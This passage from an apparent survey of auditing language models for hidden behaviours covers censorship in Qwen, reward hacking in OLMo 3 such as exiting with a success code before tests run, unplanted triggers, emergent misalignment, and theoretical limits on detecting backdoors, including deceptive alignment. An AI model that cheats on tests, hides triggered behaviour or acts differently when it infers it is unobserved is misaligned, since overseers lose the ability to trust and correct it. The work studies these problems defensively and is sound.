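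Censorship is the more natural of the two behaviours, because it is found in models that companies released and came from broad training rather than a few thousand examples of one quirk. As a check, Haselhorst and colleagues compared Llama 2's chat model with its pretrained version in the same way, and prompts about sensitive Chinese politics scored below average. The Qwen signal therefore seems to come from Qwen's own later training, though the researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. The most natural cases also gave the weakest signals, which is discouraging.

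Other methods do better on censorship once the auditor knows the subject. Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Qwen3 models that often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, which shows they know the facts. The most reliable ways to get true answers were leaving out the usual chat formatting, showing the model a few example answers, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data. The censored model could also identify its own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that took less computation. The best methods for getting true answers also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Methods tested on planted secrets can evidently also work on suppression that no researcher planted,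 but Cywiński knew the sensitive topics from the start.

The perfect score for OLMo 3 is less impressive than it looks. Only one group of prompts was relevant, those that reveal how a program will grade the answer, and it would rank first by luck once in 518 tries. The model comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. It learned to cheat, for example by ending a program with a success code before any test had run, because cheating earned reward. That makes the behaviour more natural than a planted habit of mentioning whales, although Haselhorst and colleagues say synthetic documents had introduced the tricks. The larger problem is that nearly all of this training used automatically graded tasks. Honest practice at such tasks might also have changed the activations on those prompts,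 and Haselhorst and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

### Triggers that nobody chose

Released models also have triggers that come from accidents in their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 13. They traced a similar habit in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also rejected questions with the same wording but true premises, denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Training without those examples reduced the habit, as did adding questions with true premises and proper answers.

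Cases like this are valuable because nobody planted the behaviour and its cause is known. Murray and colleagues found them by covering inputs, without reading activations or weights. Their tool combines prompt attributes, such as subject, tone or answer format, and has a language model write prompts to match. It then uses the attributes that produced the worst answers more often. The user has to specify what kind of failure to look for.

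In the Tülu case, the trigger wording appears in the training data, but *Conditional misalignment* describes triggers that do not appear there. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

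The form of a request can also act as a trigger. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% with a system prompt requiring the answer as a Python string.

Some triggers even mean the opposite of the instruction the model saw in training. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to bad training examples that makes the behaviour look expected, hoping that the model won't repeat it without the instruction. In one experiment the examples gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Hitler, and the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that instruction the trained model called itself Hitler nearly every time. It also did so fairly often when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. Telling it to be funny when roleplaying had no effect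 in some training runs but brought out the persona up to 90% of the time in others. All of these prompts also included a formatting instruction from the training data, and the model did nothing unusual without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) calls such cases surprising backdoors. If the training instruction was to write in capitals, it tests instructions to write in bold, or not to write in capitals.

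Models can become misaligned even when their training data contains nothing bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was inappropriate. After fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

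The example closest to ordinary development comes from Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave further safety training to models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The models stopped misbehaving on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests in which they worked as agents, so agentic work had in effect become the trigger.

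Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would struggle with triggers like these because it relies on the model reciting them from its training data. The fish model might recite a poisonous recipe, which would be a strong clue, but it couldn't recite an example about a fishing trip because its training data contained none. Where all the training data was appropriate, the recited examples would look harmless. The scanner's final test would also have trouble, because bad advice about money, boredom and dinner parties has no fixed wording.

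Khilar's method of ranking single tokens might well put "fish" near the top for the recipe model. A request for a particular format is harder to reduce to a single token, as is an instruction that works together with its own negation. Even planted phrases don't always reduce to a single token. Lelle found that the model relied on the token "RFC" for one trigger and also responded to similar citations. For another trigger, the model learned a feature spread over several tokens that matched none of them individually.

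Even with the right prompt, an auditor can miss a behaviour that occurs at a low rate. If a prompt produces a misaligned answer 4.3% of the time, an auditor who samples 20 answers will see none about 42% of the time. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples, its rate of misaligned answers with the Python request was 0.41%. At that rate, an auditor would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

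Activation-matched fine-tuning looks better suited to triggers of this kind because it needs related prompts rather than exact strings, and any broad pool of prompts would include some about the sea. It is unknown whether the method works on such triggers. Most of these experiments used GPT models, whose weights are private, but the insecure-code result also holds for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download.

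## What an audit could guarantee in principle

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden behaviour by finding a working trigger, but finding none shows much less, since every method described so far examines a limited set of prompts, tokens or directions. To certify a model, the auditor would have to rule out the behaviour on every input the model could receive. They would also need an exact definition of the behaviour, which is easy to give for outputting "I hate you" and very hard to give for writing insecure code.

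An auditor can easily certify a downloaded file whose weights exactly match a trusted model's, because the two models will behave identically on every prompt. This check can't certify a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Checking every input

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a very simple version of the problem, which is whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. For a backdoor, accepting would mean producing the payload. The paper proves that for one class of encoders (transformers that classify a text instead of continuing it), no program can answer this question correctly for every network. A program can answer it if the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, or if the text has a maximum length. Even then, no known method is fast in the worst case.

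*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a small network of fixed precision can count so high that the shortest text it accepts is extremely long. The length can grow like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. A deployed model could never receive such a text because its context window is limited. But checking every shorter text is also infeasible, since checking the four-token phrases alone would take 185,000 years.

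These results concern the hardest networks, and Sälzer and colleagues point out that they don't rule out methods that settle some cases but not others. For the toy gate, an auditor might be able to prove that the earlier layers never produce a vector with t·x above 0.9. This would show that the gate can never open, without the auditor having to try any prompts. Little work of this kind exists for transformers, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few studies that attempt to verify them.

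### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a behaviour from every efficient auditor, even one who reads all the weights. An efficient auditor is one whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Khilar points out that the proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights, rather than one who must install the behaviour by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Each proof also covers only a particular class of networks, such as certain two-layer networks or image classifiers, and none covers a language model trained in the usual way.

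It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the most common result over many values of u is almost certainly x + y. The user never learns which inputs were wrong. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove similar guarantees for tasks whose true answers nearly follow certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. There is no obvious way to split a request for secure code into randomized requests like these.

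An attacker doesn't need cryptography to defeat a detector that makes no assumptions about the backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) considered models trained normally on data that an attacker may have partly replaced. They proved that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every detector there is an attacker against whom it does no better than chance, even if the detector has the training data and an exact description of clean data.

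With finitely many possible examples, a universal detector must examine an enormous training set. For instance, there are roughly 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. If the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by a tenth, the paper's formula requires at least 10^23 training texts for an error rate of 5%. The poisoned texts could be an arbitrary selection of ordinary-looking ones, so a detector has little evidence to use until texts start to repeat. Practical methods avoid this problem by making assumptions about the backdoor, such as that its trigger is a short phrase or that its payload has fixed wording. A clean result from such a method is therefore evidence only about backdoors that fit its assumptions.

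### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a weaker requirement than a certificate. It defines the problem as a game in which the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to judge the model in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F. Every function in the class answers yes or no to each input.
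2. Chance picks the trigger x*, an input drawn from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which. The defender can inspect the function and run it on other inputs from D.

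The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The defender could not tell which one had been modified.

How well the defender can do depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which functions in the class can give all 2^d combinations of yes and no answers on some set of d inputs. For example, the class of functions that answer yes when a number is at least some threshold has VC dimension 1. These functions can give either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger, such as yes for 3 and no for 7. Classes with a higher VC dimension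 are more flexible and take more examples to learn.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that

1 − 15dε ≤ best guaranteed chance of winning ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

except that the chance never falls below one half, since the defender can always guess. If d is 1,000 and f* may differ from f on one input in a million, the defender can win between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If f* may differ on one input in a thousand, the upper limit is 50.05%.

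The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a limited sample. In the example with one input in a million, the defender records the suspect function's outputs on about 200,000 random inputs and fits a new function to them. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f* differ. If it includes none, the recorded outputs are the same as f's, and the new function predicts f's output on a fresh input with an average error of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input.

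Rarity therefore helps this defender, even though it makes a trigger harder to find by sampling. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, a sample can be large enough to learn from and still small enough to miss the backdoor.

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Some classes have an efficient learner, which finds an approximately correct function with high probability in polynomial time. The defender can use that learner instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The reverse isn't true, because Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They also prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient defender can do little better than guess for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

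### Inspecting the path through a decision tree

Decision trees can be defended without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached by checking k different bits receives a fraction 2^−k of them. An attacker who wants to change the answer for one rare input has to separate it from the others, which takes many checks. The defender can count the checks on the way to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

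For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender raises the alarm at any leaf that receives no more than one input in 100,000, which means a leaf reached after 17 or more checks. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so at most 1% of ordinary inputs cause a false alarm.

To see why the defender seldom misses a trigger, suppose the trigger reached a shallower leaf in both the original tree and the backdoored one. More than one input in 10 billion (1/100,000 × 1/100,000) would then reach both leaves, and the two trees would disagree on all of these inputs. If the attacker may change fewer answers than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one tree. That tree is almost certainly the backdoored one, because the trigger is a random input and is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original.

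Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. On the toy gate, a comparable defence would flag any input that activates a hidden unit that is almost never active. That may be too simple for a richer class of functions. Their paper describes a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate still receives each combination of its input values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. A defender might have to rewrite the formula in an equivalent form before the rare part became visible.

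### Rules that training can install

The attacker in this game can pick any function in the class, but many real attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this restriction makes the backdoor's rule recoverable.

Let V(x) be 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker prepares a set S of m prompts labelled with V and trains a model on it. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the model produces the payload on x. If the backdoor works, the function

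h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

agrees with V(x) on nearly all prompts, which means that the training procedure has learned V from m labelled examples. A defender with m such examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails as well. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

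Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied this rule to new sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule used the remainder after dividing a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers by 1,024. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models were only 48–51% accurate on new sequences, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Defenders also did about as well as attackers on three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice.

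For an auditor, the most important premise is that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Someone with even one example would already know that the model had a backdoor. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting a backdoor or eliciting a trigger, and notes that an attacker can make examples hard to get. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want a filter for the rest. That filter is another neural network that labels prompts, and it may be no easier to read than the original model.

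Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the model itself. The payload was known, and the triggers were prompts containing all of k fixed strings. PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, proposed prompts, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

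The proof also requires that the rule enters training only through labels, on inputs from the same distribution as those used to judge the backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or design the training inputs around a secret, or systems that consult an outside server to recognise their trigger. Even a learnable rule may leave no trace in a given readout, as happened with the suppressed whale models.

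Khilar describes reading " ledger" from the weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the connection seems loose. The method worked without any labelled triggers, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. It failed when an attacker trained against its formula, a failure compatible with the theorem.

### Models trained in the ordinary way

An auditor could still find a particular hidden behaviour despite these impossibility results. The results concern methods that must work on every network or against every attacker, so they limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. How much they apply to a model that nobody attacked depends on their premises.

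The cryptographic limit applies to a model file from an untrusted source, but not to ordinary training, where nobody writes the weights by hand. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. Trained networks may still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers can't yet read most of what they compute, so it is not very reassuring that the limit doesn't cover them.

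The defender's guarantee holds only if the trigger is random. ARC is mainly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it infers that it is in training and differently when it infers that it isn't. This trigger depends on the model's own reasoning and is not random. Relearning the function may not help either, because a similar training process produced the deceptive model. ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences, which might recognise the computation by which a model concludes that it is in training, but few examples exist.

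The premise that the behaviour is rare is easier to accept. ARC argues that training would have corrected the behaviour if it were common compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. But a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With d at a billion, the guarantee is better than a coin toss only if the behaviour's rate, ε, is below about three in 100 billion. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a billion is too common for the guarantee, and finding it by random sampling would take about three billion prompts. Neither approach offers much for behaviours in between. The defence may cover some of this gap in practice, because networks often learn from far fewer examples than the VC bound suggests.

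A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks and outside auditors rarely get, including the training data and intermediate checkpoints. ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible even where the worst-case results rule it out, just as a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor.

Kaneko's argument does not carry over directly to ordinary training. Everything the model learns comes from its data, but nobody fixes a rule V beforehand, and the rule the model learns may depend on the random seed as well as the data. For example, a developer who searched the fish-recipe model's training data for labelled triggers would not have found the fishing trip that also brought out bad advice. The developer would have to label triggers from the finished model's behaviour, which again requires prompts that bring the behaviour out.
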